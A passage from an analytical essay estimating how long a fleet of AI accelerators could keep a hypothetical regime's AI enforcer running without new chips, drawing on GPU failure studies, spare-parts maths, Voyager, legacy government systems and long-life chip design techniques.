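Shilov's article, published by Tom's Hardware, also popularised a claim that data-centre GPUs last one to two years in heavy use, and three at most. The claim came from a post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit, because modern GPUs give off 700 watts of heat or more.

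Goedecke looked for the original interview. He suspects the screenshot came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, because it resembled others that Tech Fund had credited to Tegus. He points out that such experts have a reason to sound confident about things they haven't measured. The quotation gives an opinion about lifespan but doesn't include a count of failed GPUs.

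It also fits badly with the 9% figure in the same article. At that rate, about three quarters of GPUs would still work after three years, even if every interruption at Meta had permanently disabled one. For nearly all to fail by then, the failure rate would have to rise steeply in the second or third year. Delta's A100s showed no such rise, although they ran cooler and less intensively than GPUs at a large AI company. Titan's failures did increase in the third year, but the resistors caused the increase, and most of its GPUs lasted longer than three years. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set of GPUs for Titan's successor, Summit, which ran more than 27,000 of them from 2018 to 2024.

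Companies that run large fleets report much longer lives. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* cites Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying that TPUs seven and eight years old were still running at 100% utilisation. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest could have been in use for more than five years by then.

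Both statements reached the public through executives whose companies gain if customers and investors believe that chips last. Neither includes the number of chips that failed. A fleet can contain eight-year-old TPUs even if half of the original ones have failed, and Goedecke notes that Amazon might be drawing on a stock of unused A100s to repair its servers. If the statements are true, they do rule out a maximum lifespan of three years. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* provides first-hand evidence from the operator of a smaller system, Delta. It lists 105 A100 servers, one fewer than Cui and colleagues had counted, alongside newer H200 machines.

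### Physical life and economic life

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "lifespan". An accelerator's physical life ends when it no longer works reliably. Its economic life ends when its owner would do better to give its space and electricity to a newer one. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company with a fixed supply of electricity could therefore get two and a half times as much computing by replacing working A100s with B100s. Oak Ridge shut down its Titan supercomputer when it was still the twelfth-fastest in the world.

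The economic limit on a chip's life depends on its owner being able to buy a better one. Goedecke argues that if money for AI ran out, companies would probably keep their existing GPUs running for six years or longer. A regime under embargo would have even less reason to retire a working chip.

Early retirement also limits the long-term failure data that such a regime would need. When a company scraps a working accelerator after five years, nobody learns how much longer it would have lasted.

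### How young the evidence is

Most of the world's AI chips are too new to show how they age. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace and nobody had retired anything, the average age of all that computing power would be:

9 months / ln 2 ≈ 13 months

Only a sixteenth of the total computing power would be more than three years old, and about 1% more than five. The average chip would be somewhat older than the average unit of computing power, because each newer chip provides more of it.

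The field studies have the same limitation. Lablup recorded 17 failure events among its B200s, but over only 55 days. Delta's records cover 146 days for the H100 and 895 for the A100. Titan's cover a much longer period, but its GPUs used ordinary graphics memory instead of the stacked high-bandwidth memory that now causes more of Meta's interruptions than any other component. None of these studies could have detected it if high-bandwidth memory started to wear out in its sixth year.

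## How long would a fleet of AI chips last if no new ones came?

Suppose an embargo or a war cuts a regime off from new accelerators for good, and it has a million in service. Start with the generous assumption that they fail at random and never wear out, with a mean life of ten years. While k chips are working, the average wait for the next failure is the mean life, τ, divided by k. At first a chip fails about every five minutes, and once only one is left, it lasts another ten years on average. Adding up all the waits gives the average time until the last of n chips fails:

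T = τ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ τ (ln n + 0.58)

A fleet of a million chips would last about 144 years, and a second million would add only seven. To last a thousand years, the fleet would need about 10⁴³ chips, which would outweigh the Sun even if each weighed a gram.

The AI enforcer would probably stop being useful long before the last chip failed, because one chip can't monitor a whole country. A fleet of n chips takes about τ ln(n/m) to shrink to m chips, so this fleet would be down to a thousand after 69 years.

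Redundancy improves accuracy much more than it extends the fleet's lifetime. When machines vote on a result, as Forethought proposes, the error rate falls exponentially as their number grows. But the regime has to multiply its fleet by ten for each additional 23 years of operation.

### What repair changes

Replacing failed machines extends a system's life far more than starting with more of them. Engineers often run two machines as a mirrored pair, so that either can keep running alone while someone replaces the other. The pair fails only if the second machine breaks down before the replacement is running.

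With two machines in service, one of them fails every MTTF/2 on average. The chance that the other fails during the repair is about MTTR/MTTF, so the pair gets through roughly MTTF/MTTR repairs before its luck runs out. Its expected life is therefore:

T ≈ MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

If each machine lasts ten years on average and a replacement takes a week, the pair lasts about 2,600 years. If a replacement takes a year, the pair lasts about 50. (The formula assumes that repairs are quick compared with the machine's life. The exact version adds 1.5 × MTTF, or 15 years here, which is all the pair would get with no repairs.)

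Keeping the pair running for 2,600 years would take around 520 new machines, one every five years. The formula also assumes that the two machines fail independently, but machines from the same batch don't always do so, as Titan's faulty resistors showed.

### What wear-out changes

So far, an old chip has been no more likely to fail than a new one. The table below compares two fleets with the same mean life, 13.6 years. One has a constant failure rate, and the other wears out, following a Weibull distribution with a shape (γ) of 4 and a scale (α) of 15 years. These values are assumptions chosen to show the effect of wear-out, not measurements of accelerators.

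| Share of the fleet still working | Constant failure rate | Wear-out |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 9 years | 14 years |
| A tenth | 31 years | 18 years |
| A thousandth | 94 years | 24 years |
| A millionth | 188 years | 29 years |

The fleet that wears out does better at first. After five years it has lost about 1% of its chips, while the other fleet has lost 31%, so an operator with only five years of records would think it the safer one. Then nearly all of it fails within about fifteen years, and extra chips hardly help at that stage. If a regime needs a fixed number of working chips, starting with a million times that number instead of a thousand times adds less than five years to the fleet's life.

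Failure rates from the field can therefore be badly misleading about the long run. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a web page that pools published studies, estimates that about 4% of data-centre GPUs fail permanently each year, with a range of 2.5 to 6%. At a constant 4%, a fleet would take about 170 years to shrink to a thousandth of its size, but wear-out could make that far shorter. The estimate is indirect, because none of the studies reports a permanent failure rate. It relies partly on Cui and colleagues' recommendation of 5% spare GPUs for Delta, but they calculated that figure for GPUs that would return to service within hours.

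### The parts around the chips

A working accelerator is useless in a server whose power supply has failed. The failure rates of a server's essential parts add up, as do those of the failure mechanisms inside a chip.

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, draws up a maintenance budget for a one-megawatt data centre in orbit. The failure rates in it are planning assumptions that a builder would have to check by testing. Some of them are:

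| Part | Number in service | Assumed to fail each year | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute unit | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Storage module | 700 | 3% | 21 |
| Transceiver for data links | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Network switch | 40 | 8% | 3.2 |
| Power converter | 160 | 1.5% | 2.4 |
| Coolant pump | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |

The full budget comes to about 70 failures a year, only a third of them in the compute units. That share barely changes if parts that only a spacecraft needs, such as solar panels and thrusters, are left out.

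Many of the supporting parts also wear out in ways that silicon doesn't. Fan bearings lose their lubricant. The electrolytic capacitors that smooth the current in power supplies contain a liquid that slowly dries out, especially when they run hot. The small lasers in optical links dim with age. A regime that can still make fans and capacitors may be able to replace these parts for a long time, but if it can make nothing, they could limit how long its accelerators remain usable.

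### Spares on the shelf

The 144-year figure assumes that all million chips age from the first day. But the regime could run a thousand and store the rest. With a mean life of ten years, about a hundred of those running would fail each year. If stored chips never went bad, the stock would last almost 10,000 years.

How much of that the regime would get depends on how well the chips keep. If S is the number of spares, D the number of chips that fail in service each year, and s the fraction of stored chips that go bad each year, the stock lasts:

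T = (1/s) ln(1 + sS/D)

If 0.1% of the stored chips go bad each year, the fleet lasts about 2,400 years, and at 1% about 460. At 10%, storing a chip is no better than running it, and the fleet's lifetime falls back to 69 years. These rates are also assumptions, but there is some reason to expect a low one, because an unpowered chip avoids most of the wear that comes with use. It can still corrode, so the regime would want to keep it somewhere dry.

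Complete servers probably deteriorate faster in storage than bare chips. Flash memory holds data as electric charge, which leaks away slowly when the power is off, and a heavily used drive can lose data within a few years or less. The regime could protect the AI enforcer's weights by copying them onto fresh drives or another medium. But servers also use flash for their firmware, the software that starts them up. If the firmware is corrupted, a server with sound hardware won't start until someone finds a good copy and the equipment to load it. Electrolytic capacitors can also degrade in storage.

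Testing the spares every few years would catch much of this, as long as someone keeps track of them. Turyshev writes that "a spare whose configuration is unknown is not available capacity", and so recommends recording each spare's manufacturing batch, test history, firmware version and storage conditions.

Ordinary operators hold far fewer spares than a regime would need, because they expect another delivery. Turyshev estimates the number of spares needed for a part as ΛL + z√(ΛL), where Λ is the number that fail each year, L is the wait for new supplies, in years, and z sets the safety margin. For 200 compute units and a six-month wait, 21 spares give about a 99% chance of not running out. For a fifty-year wait, the same formula gives 1,281 spares, or more than six for every unit in service, even if none go bad in storage.

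The formula treats failures as independent, but a defective batch or a bad software update could use up many spares at once. Turyshev therefore advises holding a complete extra set for each such event that the designers can foresee. The regime would have to buy all these spares before its supply stopped. Titan's operators discovered the problem with their resistors only after Nvidia had stopped making the card.

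### Stripping machines and running them gently

Broken machines are another source of parts. Suppose a server needs five kinds of part, each with a constant failure rate and a mean life of fifty years. The server then lasts ten years on average. If technicians move good parts from broken servers into others, the number of working servers falls only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part, so the fleet declines at about a fifth of the rate.

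Real servers would gain less, because some parts fail much more often than others and some can't be separated. A regime without a specialised factory could not combine working memory from one accelerator with working logic from another. Connectors also wear each time someone unplugs them. Turyshev still expects stripping servers for parts to be worthwhile even for a fairly small data centre, since it takes little equipment. Turyshev lists motors, sensors, connectors and optical modules among the parts worth saving. Repairing semiconductors comes last.

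A regime could also run its chips more slowly and keep them cooler. In the wear-out example, if heat caused all of the wear, cooling the chips from 85 °C to 65 °C would make them last 3.8 times as long, and the fleet would take 92 years instead of 24 to shrink to a thousandth of its original size. No realistic number of extra chips would add as much time, but this is an upper estimate because cooling does not slow every kind of damage. The slower chips would also do less computing each year.

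### Two years on the sea floor

Microsoft has tested what happens when nobody can repair a data centre. In 2018 its Project Natick lowered a sealed steel tube full of servers to the sea floor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of the 855 servers (864 according to Microsoft) failed in 25 months and 8 days, compared with 8 of 135 in an ordinary data centre on land. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page puts the failure rate at one-eighth of that on land. With only 14 failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between a third and a twenty-fourth.

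Microsoft had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen. Its researchers suspected that the main reasons for the result were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into the equipment, but they had not yet confirmed this when they announced the result. If they were right, technicians on land cause some of the failures they fix. A regime could store its spares in nitrogen at little cost.

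Microsoft's underwater test was too short to show how long the servers would have lasted. Six failures in about 1,800 server-years would mean an average life of 300 years if the failure rate stayed constant. But the fleet described earlier, which is almost all gone after 24 years, would on average lose only a third of a server to wear in a test of this size and length. Microsoft planned to take failed servers offline and replace the whole set about every five years. The project is no longer active, although the head of Microsoft's cloud operations told DCD that it had worked.

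### Data centres in orbit

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe a Google proposal to fly TPUs on clusters of solar-powered satellites. Technicians replace failed TPUs by hand on Earth, but the researchers regard that as impracticable in space and consider extra chips the simplest solution.

Spare chips are a reasonable solution for the proposed five-year satellite missions. If 4% of the chips failed each year, launching 22% more than the satellites needed would cover the expected losses. Even if the failure rate didn't rise as the chips aged, a fifty-year mission would have to start with 7.4 times as many chips as it used at the end, and a two-century mission with about 3,000 times as many.

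The Google team also put a TPU in a proton beam to test how it would withstand radiation in orbit. Its high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, or about 13 years' exposure in the planned orbit. In the other tests, one chip kept working up to 15,000 rad, or a century's worth. The beam delivered those doses far faster than space would, so the test did not cover decades of heat and use. Radiation also caused silent data corruption about once per 17 rad, or nine times a year for each chip in orbit. The researchers think that rate is probably acceptable for running a model but want more study of its effect on training.

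SpaceX plans a much larger system of a million satellites. The US communications regulator approved the plan in November 2026, with the first satellite due in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its application, rules out deliberately manoeuvring one spacecraft close to another, so the satellites will not visit each other for repairs. The company plans to dispose of each one when its mission ends. If they last five years, the lifespan that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use for SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites, keeping a million in service would take 200,000 new ones a year. If launches stopped and failures were random, the last satellite would fail after about 72 years.

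Turyshev's design relies on robots that swap failed units for spares. As long as deliveries continue, spares reduce the capacity lost during the wait for a replacement. In one example, a failure disables a tenth of the data centre once every five years. If each replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the data centre loses 1% of its total capacity over time. A reserve unit already in orbit that can start within a day reduces the loss to about 0.006%.

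Robotic repair still requires a supply of parts. In Turyshev's central case, the data centre receives 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, about a tenth of its mass, and more than half of that is for planned upgrades and scheduled replacements. Turyshev considers a design with no physical servicing acceptable only while few parts fail or need replacing. For data centres in deep space, where deliveries would take too long, Turyshev recommends designing for "graceful depletion and local manufacture".

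## How have old computers been kept running for decades?

NASA's two Voyager probes have been flying since 1977 without receiving any spare parts, which makes them the closest existing example of a computer system that has lost its suppliers. The US nuclear forces, air traffic controllers and tax collectors also use systems that are decades old, but they can still hire technicians, buy some parts and pay someone to remake others.

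### The Voyager probes

Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data in November 2023. NASA (2024) traced the fault to one of its three onboard computers, which packages the probe's measurements before the radio sends them. A memory chip had probably failed, corrupting about 3% of that computer's memory, including some of its software. A high-energy particle may have hit the chip, or the chip may have worn out after 46 years.

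Nobody could replace the chip. The engineers could resend the lost code from Earth, but they needed working memory to hold it. No free space was large enough for all the code, so they divided it into sections and stored these in other parts of the memory. They then adjusted the sections so that they still worked together and updated every reference to the old locations. The first usable data on the probe's condition came back after five months.

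Other losses are permanent. The probes get their electricity from decaying plutonium, and each loses about 4 watts of power a year, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Each probe carried ten science instruments and now runs three. Some of the others finished their work once the probes had passed the planets, but engineers have switched off more to save power. They are following an order that the mission's scientists and engineers agreed on years ago, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026).

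In September 2026, NASA engineers turned off three devices on Voyager 1 and switched on three others that do the same job with less power. Without the swap, they would have had to turn off another instrument as early as summer 2027. They had already made the same swap on Voyager 2, which can now run its three instruments for longer than expected, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026).

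Voyager 1 then had two faults within a month. In October it lost contact with Earth for about 48 hours, and engineers later found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had taken over. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November the team learned the probe had stopped sending science and engineering data. Its radio signal still arrives but carries no data. According to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026), this means the antenna, the transmitter and the computer that aims the probe at Earth must still work. Any test takes at least two days, because a command takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24.

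The data had not returned by the end of November, when *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) was published, but the project manager expects to recover it. *Light-day journey* puts the cost of running the two probes at $5–7 million a year. The head of the NASA division that operates the probes worries less about power than about a diaphragm that is breaking up in a fuel tank and could disable the thrusters, which keep a probe's antenna pointed at Earth.

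The Voyager spacecraft have gone without supplies, but the engineers, their computers and the 70-metre antennas that pick up the signal are on Earth, where NASA can replace them. An AI enforcer under embargo would have to diagnose and repair its machines with equipment that was also ageing.

Voyager has also lasted unusually long. When Foust was writing, NASA was shutting down Terra, an Earth-observing satellite launched in 1999, because its systems were ageing and its orbit was drifting. Even Terra had lasted more than four times its planned six years. Estimates of a computer's life based on famous old machines leave out the ones that failed or were scrapped.

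### The nuclear command system

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries orders to American nuclear forces. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the system ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The office also reported that spare parts were obsolete and hard to find, in an audit quoted by PBS's *Government wastes billions of dollars on old computers, report says*.

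The Air Force replaced the floppy disks in SACCS, its nuclear messaging system, with solid-state storage in June 2019. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* describes how technicians maintained the rest of the hardware. A failed circuit board in a modern computer is usually thrown away and replaced, but SACCS technicians repaired the board itself, which could mean spending hours at a microscope to replace one copper wire.

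Young airmen tested the equipment and passed faulty parts to civilian repairers, some of whom had done the job for more than ten years. The Air Force hired civilians because airmen would have needed years of training to reach the same standard. It had much less trouble with the software, which its young programmers constantly rewrote to make it easier to maintain.

Skilled repair has kept the SACCS network running, but the Air Force doesn't expect that to work forever. In its budget papers for 2019, it planned to replace the whole network with a Navy message system. Six budgets later, a replacement was still in development. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the 2025 request, describes the existing equipment as unsustainable because its parts are obsolete. The programme that pays for the replacement and other nuclear communications work had about $150 million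 for development from 2016 to 2024, and the Air Force planned to keep spending until at least 2029.

### Air traffic control

In 2023 the failure of an ageing computer system shut down American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 as unsustainable and another 54 as potentially unsustainable, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024). Systems rated unsustainable have serious shortages of spare parts and maintenance funding, and little or no money for newer technology. Another problem GAO lists is that fewer and fewer people understand the old equipment.

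Age was a poor guide to which systems were unsustainable. GAO identified 17 systems that were both critical and unsustainable. One was 50 years old, but three others were two, six and seven years old. A new system can be unsustainable if its owner has no spare parts or no budget to maintain it.

The FAA has been trying to modernise since the 1980s. Congress gave it $12.5 billion for a faster attempt in July 2025, and the first phase is due to finish in December 2028. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with optical fibre. But it was running 11,389 separate project schedules without a master schedule, so different teams had booked work at the same sites. It also had no reliable estimate of the total cost.

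Other parts of the work are going slowly. Phillips (2026) writes in *FAA to finally phase out floppy disks from air traffic control systems* that the FAA needs two more years to get rid of the floppy disks at hundreds of facilities. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that only 1.6% of the new radars are in place, and that supply problems, tariffs and damaged units have delayed completion to September 2028. Congress provides roughly $4 billion a year for modernisation, but the FAA's head told lawmakers that most of it goes on maintaining old systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*.

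On 13 November 2026 a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States. The FAA said its old equipment became unstable when the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026). An ordinary modern web server could handle that rate.

The FAA can buy parts, hire people and spend billions of dollars, but it still struggles to replace thousands of machines without interrupting service. A regime that found a new source of chips would face the same difficulty if its AI enforcer had to keep working throughout the replacement.

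### Old programs on newer machines

Some well-known old computer systems are old software running on much newer hardware. The US Treasury's main file of individual taxpayers was about 56 years old in 2016, according to GAO. Its programmers wrote it in assembly language, which specifies a processor's instructions one by one, and it ran on an IBM mainframe. IBM still sells mainframes that can run programs written for its 1960s models, so the Treasury can replace the machine and keep the program.

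GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 federal systems that most need modernising. It withholds their names for security reasons but reports each one's age and whether anyone still supports its hardware and system software. The Treasury's two systems, aged 59 and 51, still have that support. Their weak point is the shortage of people who know assembly language and COBOL, a business programming language from 1959.

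Of the 11 systems, the six with supported hardware and software have an average age of 49, while the four without have an average age of 34. The auditors could not determine whether the other one was supported. The difference could be chance, because the list is short and GAO chose these systems for their bad state. But it fits the idea that a computer system can grow very old if someone keeps making machines for it. By contrast, the manufacturers of the Environmental Protection Agency's 51-year-old system no longer support its hardware, and the agency can't fix the system's known security flaws without replacing it.

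US agencies have also been slow to replace their old systems. GAO named ten critical old systems in 2019, and by February 2025 the agencies had finished modernising three of them. The Treasury has incomplete plans for its two systems, and the Defense Department has no plan for a 60-year-old system. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

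Nuclear plants can stay in operation longer than the companies that made their computers. Digital Equipment Corporation launched the PDP-11, a popular minicomputer, in 1970, and the company ceased to exist after a takeover in 1998. In 2013, GE Canada was looking for PDP-11 programmers to support robots at nuclear plants, whose operators expected to keep using PDP-11s until 2050.

Owners of old computers can use an emulator, a program that makes a new computer imitate an old one, instruction by instruction, so that the old software runs unchanged. The new computer may need dozens of instructions to imitate one old instruction, but owners rarely notice because a modern processor is thousands of times faster than a PDP-11. If the old computer controls equipment, engineers also have to reproduce its timing and its connections to sensors and motors.

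### Finding parts and remaking chips

When a manufacturer is about to stop making a part, it often lets customers place a final order. This is called a lifetime buy, because the customer tries to order enough to last the rest of the system's life. The customer has to guess how many parts will fail over several decades, usually before any have begun to wear out.

An owner can strip parts from retired machines, as long as other owners are still retiring theirs. The next option is to design a substitute. The U.S. Air Force has a supply organisation that re-engineers parts for ageing aircraft when nobody can produce or repair the originals. If the drawings are missing, engineers have to reverse-engineer a surviving part, measuring its dimensions and behaviour until they can specify a new one.

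Obsolete chips are harder to replace because making a substitute requires a chip factory. Since the late 1980s, the US Defense Logistics Agency has funded one solution, the Generalized Emulation of Microcircuits programme, which the research institute SRI International runs. SRI keeps a stock of part-finished wafers with a standard array of transistors. To replace a chip, its engineers add metal wiring that connects those transistors into a circuit with the same functions. The new chip has the same pins as the old one and matches its voltages and timing, so a technician can fit it without altering the board. Its internal design can be quite different, so one kind of wafer can be used to replace many discontinued chips.

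The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency near Sacramento, California, preserves chip manufacturing processes by licensing them from chip companies and running them in its own small fab. When a company no longer finds it worthwhile to make a chip that the armed forces need, the agency can produce a small batch.

With these two programmes, the Pentagon doesn't need a particular company to keep a particular product on sale, but it still needs a chip industry to supply blank wafers, chemicals, and tools and spare parts for the fab. The programmes also deal mostly with chips far simpler than an accelerator.

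### AI tools for old code

AI could make up for part of the shortage of programmers who know old languages. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley said that an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models had reviewed nine million lines of old code in about five months. The tool turns the code into plain-English specifications that programmers can use to write a modern version. The bank itself estimated that this had saved 280,000 hours of work, but that figure doesn't show how well the rewritten programs will run in ten years.

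An AI enforcer could probably maintain its own software in the same way and adapt it to whatever machines the regime managed to get, which would remove one reason to keep human programmers. But software was already easier to maintain than hardware at SACCS, where recruits could maintain the code while the Air Force relied on experienced civilians to repair the boards.

### What would work for a data centre of accelerators?

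Voyager's engineers moved code away from a broken memory chip by hand. An H100 similarly replaces a bad row of memory with a spare one, but does so automatically, until it runs out of spares. A regime could also plan what to switch off as its accelerators failed, as Voyager's engineers did with the spacecraft's instruments. For example, the AI enforcer might stop reading everyone's messages before it stopped commanding the police.

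The repair methods used at SACCS would suit the simpler equipment in a data centre. A technician with a soldering iron can replace a capacitor in a power supply or a connector on a circuit board, but can't repair the inside of an accelerator such as an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The H100's memory holds more than a million times as much as all the computers on a Voyager probe, which have about 70 kilobytes in total.

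Old chips also had thicker wires and produced less heat than an accelerator, which gave them more physical margin. The survival of a 1970s computer is therefore weak evidence that an H100 could last as long.

An AI model is in one respect easier to move to new hardware than the programs at the Treasury or in a nuclear plant. Its weights are numbers, and any computer with enough memory can do the arithmetic on them. The regime would have to rewrite only the fairly small amount of software that organises the calculation for a particular chip, and wouldn't need to emulate the old accelerator.

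Speed is the obstacle. Emulating a PDP-11 works because its replacement is so much faster, but a regime that had lost access to leading-edge chips would be moving its AI enforcer onto slower ones. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations that language models use every second. A 100-megahertz Pentium, a good desktop processor of the mid-1990s, managed at most about 10⁸. It would take about ten million Pentiums to match one H100:

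10¹⁵ / 10⁸ = 10⁷

At 10 watts each, the Pentiums would draw 100 megawatts, compared with 700 watts for the H100. This is close to a worst case, because a chip designed for AI would do much better than a Pentium even on an old process node. The regime could also use a smaller model or wait longer for answers. A week's delay might be acceptable for an AI judge interpreting the constitution, but not for a system that has to follow millions of people through cameras.

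Most of the long-lived systems on Earth have been supported by an industry, even when their own manufacturer no longer existed. The Treasury's programs have lasted for more than half a century because IBM kept making compatible mainframes, which it did because banks, airlines and other governments were buying them too. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no outside customers to share the cost of a chip industry, so it would have to maintain one for its own needs.

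## Can computing hardware be designed to last many decades?

A regime that had to support its own chip industry would need fewer new chips if each one lasted longer. Engineers know many ways to extend a chip's life, but most of them make the chip slower, use more electricity or require more silicon. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* puts the start of wear-out at 7 to 10 years of operation. That age is partly a commercial choice, since manufacturers have little reason to pay for chips that outlast the products they go into.

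### Older nodes and wider margins

The simplest way to make a chip last longer is to use an older process node. Its transistors have thicker insulation and its wires are wider, which lowers the electric fields and current densities that wear a chip out. With funding from the European Space Agency, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics adapted its 65-nanometre process for spacecraft. Scholastique and Hili (2017), in *KIPSAT2.X Development of a Deep Sub Micron 65nm Rad Hard Library*, rate the adapted process for 20 years with the silicon at 125 °C.

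By the Arrhenius formula, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 20 years at 125 °C corresponds to about 750 years at 65 °C. That figure is not a safe basis for planning, because it covers only damage that heat accelerates as that activation energy predicts. The 20 years is also a projection, since STMicroelectronics qualified the commercial version of the process in 2007 and the oldest chips from it are not yet 20 years old.

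Designers can also add a guard band, which means running the clock slower than a new chip could manage or setting the voltage higher than it needs. The extra voltage wastes power for the chip's whole life. The slower clock costs performance, but the loss need not be large. In the earlier example of a transistor on a 0.8-volt supply, ten years of drift raised the threshold by 50 millivolts and slowed the transistor by 11%. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* gives 0.17 as the exponent for bias temperature instability (BTI), so drift grows very slowly with time:

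50 mV × (100/10)^0.17 ≈ 74 mV after a century

That would slow the transistor by 17%. Hot-carrier damage builds up faster, in proportion to time raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.7. If it caused half of the first decade's drift and grew with the square root of time, the slowdown after a century would be about 30%. On this estimate, a chip clocked at three-quarters of its original speed could tolerate a hundred years of transistor drift. The slower clock would not stop insulation from breaking down or wires from failing, so a long-life design also needs lower voltage, wider wires and good cooling.

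Designers can make a chip last longer by strengthening only some of its transistors. In one simulated 65-nanometre design that *Extending Silicon Lifetime* describes, protecting 1% of the logic gates kept the slowdown within 10% over a decade. Designers usually protect a gate by widening its transistors, which takes up more silicon and leaks more current. Another method, setting stricter timing targets for the signal paths that will age most, more than tripled a circuit's life with little extra area. Combining such methods doesn't multiply their gains, because they mostly counter the same drift.

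### Sensors and adaptive voltage

A fixed margin has to suit the worst chip in the hottest place. Sensors on the chip let each one use only the margin it needs. A common type is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, which are circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. The signal chases itself around the loop at a frequency of:

f = 1 / (2Nt)

N is the number of inverters and t is the delay through each one. As the transistors age, t rises and the frequency falls. Temperature and supply voltage also change the frequency, so engineers must correct for them. The sensor itself also ages. Electromigration is harder to monitor because a wire's resistance stays steady for a long time and then suddenly rises.

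In the ageing simulation by Xie and colleagues, sensors triggered voltage increases of 10 millivolts at a time, which raised the supply voltage from 0.90 to 1.02 volts over ten years. When the circuit running the language model Llama 3 8B could leave some timing errors uncorrected, six of the model's nine types of calculation never needed an increase. Two of the other three were much more sensitive to errors, and one of those two still ended at 1.01 volts. On average across all nine types, the circuit used 14% less power over its life than one that corrected every error.

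The simulation stops at ten years and covers only two kinds of wear, bias temperature instability (BTI) and hot-carrier damage. Higher voltage also shortens the life of the gate insulation, so a chip meant to last forty years could not simply keep adding voltage steps.

### Rest, spare circuits and voting

Chips can switch off the sections they aren't using, which cools those sections and lets some of the BTI damage heal. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* describes a scheduler that gave processor cores recovery periods and reduced their rate of ageing by about 35% over ten years. Other designs move work from worn sections to less worn ones. Self-healing designs schedule recovery early, before the damage becomes permanent, and in flash memory this increased endurance by up to nine times. Recovery periods reduce output, since a circuit that is idle half the time does half the work.

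Spare circuits are already common. Nvidia's H100 has 144 computing units on its die but uses only 132, so that Nvidia can sell dies with a few defects. A long-life version might keep the unused units switched off and turn them on as others fail, much as the H100 already replaces faulty rows of memory with spare ones.

Triple redundancy applies majority voting to three copies of a circuit. If each copy has a probability r of still working, the chance that at least two of them do is:

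R = 3r² − 2r³

If copies fail at random and last 50 years on average, a single copy has a 9.5% chance of failing within five years, while the trio has a 2.5% chance. Over fifty years the trio is more likely to fail than a single copy, at 69% against 63%, because it stops working once any two copies have failed. The trio's mean life is five-sixths that of a single copy.

Voting on smaller pieces solves this. If designers divide the same circuit into 100 equal blocks and triple each block separately, the whole has a 97% chance of working after fifty years, assuming the voting circuits never fail. This design needs more than three times the silicon and electricity of a single circuit. It helps mainly with random failures, because three copies that wear out at the same age will still fail together.

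### Packages and the parts around the chip

Most chips have plastic packages, which slowly let moisture in. Military and space chips often have sealed ceramic ones. In a formula Livingston gives in *SSB-1* for corrosion in plastic packages, a part's life is inversely proportional to the cube of the relative humidity, so halving the humidity makes the part last eight times as long. A regime could get much of the benefit of ceramic by drying the air in its data centres, though very dry air makes damage from static electricity more likely.

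Ceramic packages get harder to build as chips need more connections. The GR740, a 65-nanometre European space processor, has 625 connections. According to Cobham Gaisler's *GR740 Qualification Results* (2021), its package needed four tiers of very thin gold wire, with an extra layer where the gold meets the chip's aluminium pads. The company's next processor has a plastic package with 1,752 connections. Sealing an accelerator and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory in ceramic would probably be harder still.

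Designers can also leave out the parts that age fastest. A space computer board described in BAE Systems' *RAD5545 SpaceVPX single-board computer* (2025) has no fan, because heat leaves through its metal frame. It keeps three copies of everything in its flash memory. A small magnetic memory, available as an option, doesn't leak charge as flash does. The main memory is on a plug-in module that a technician can replace.

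### What existing long-life chips achieve

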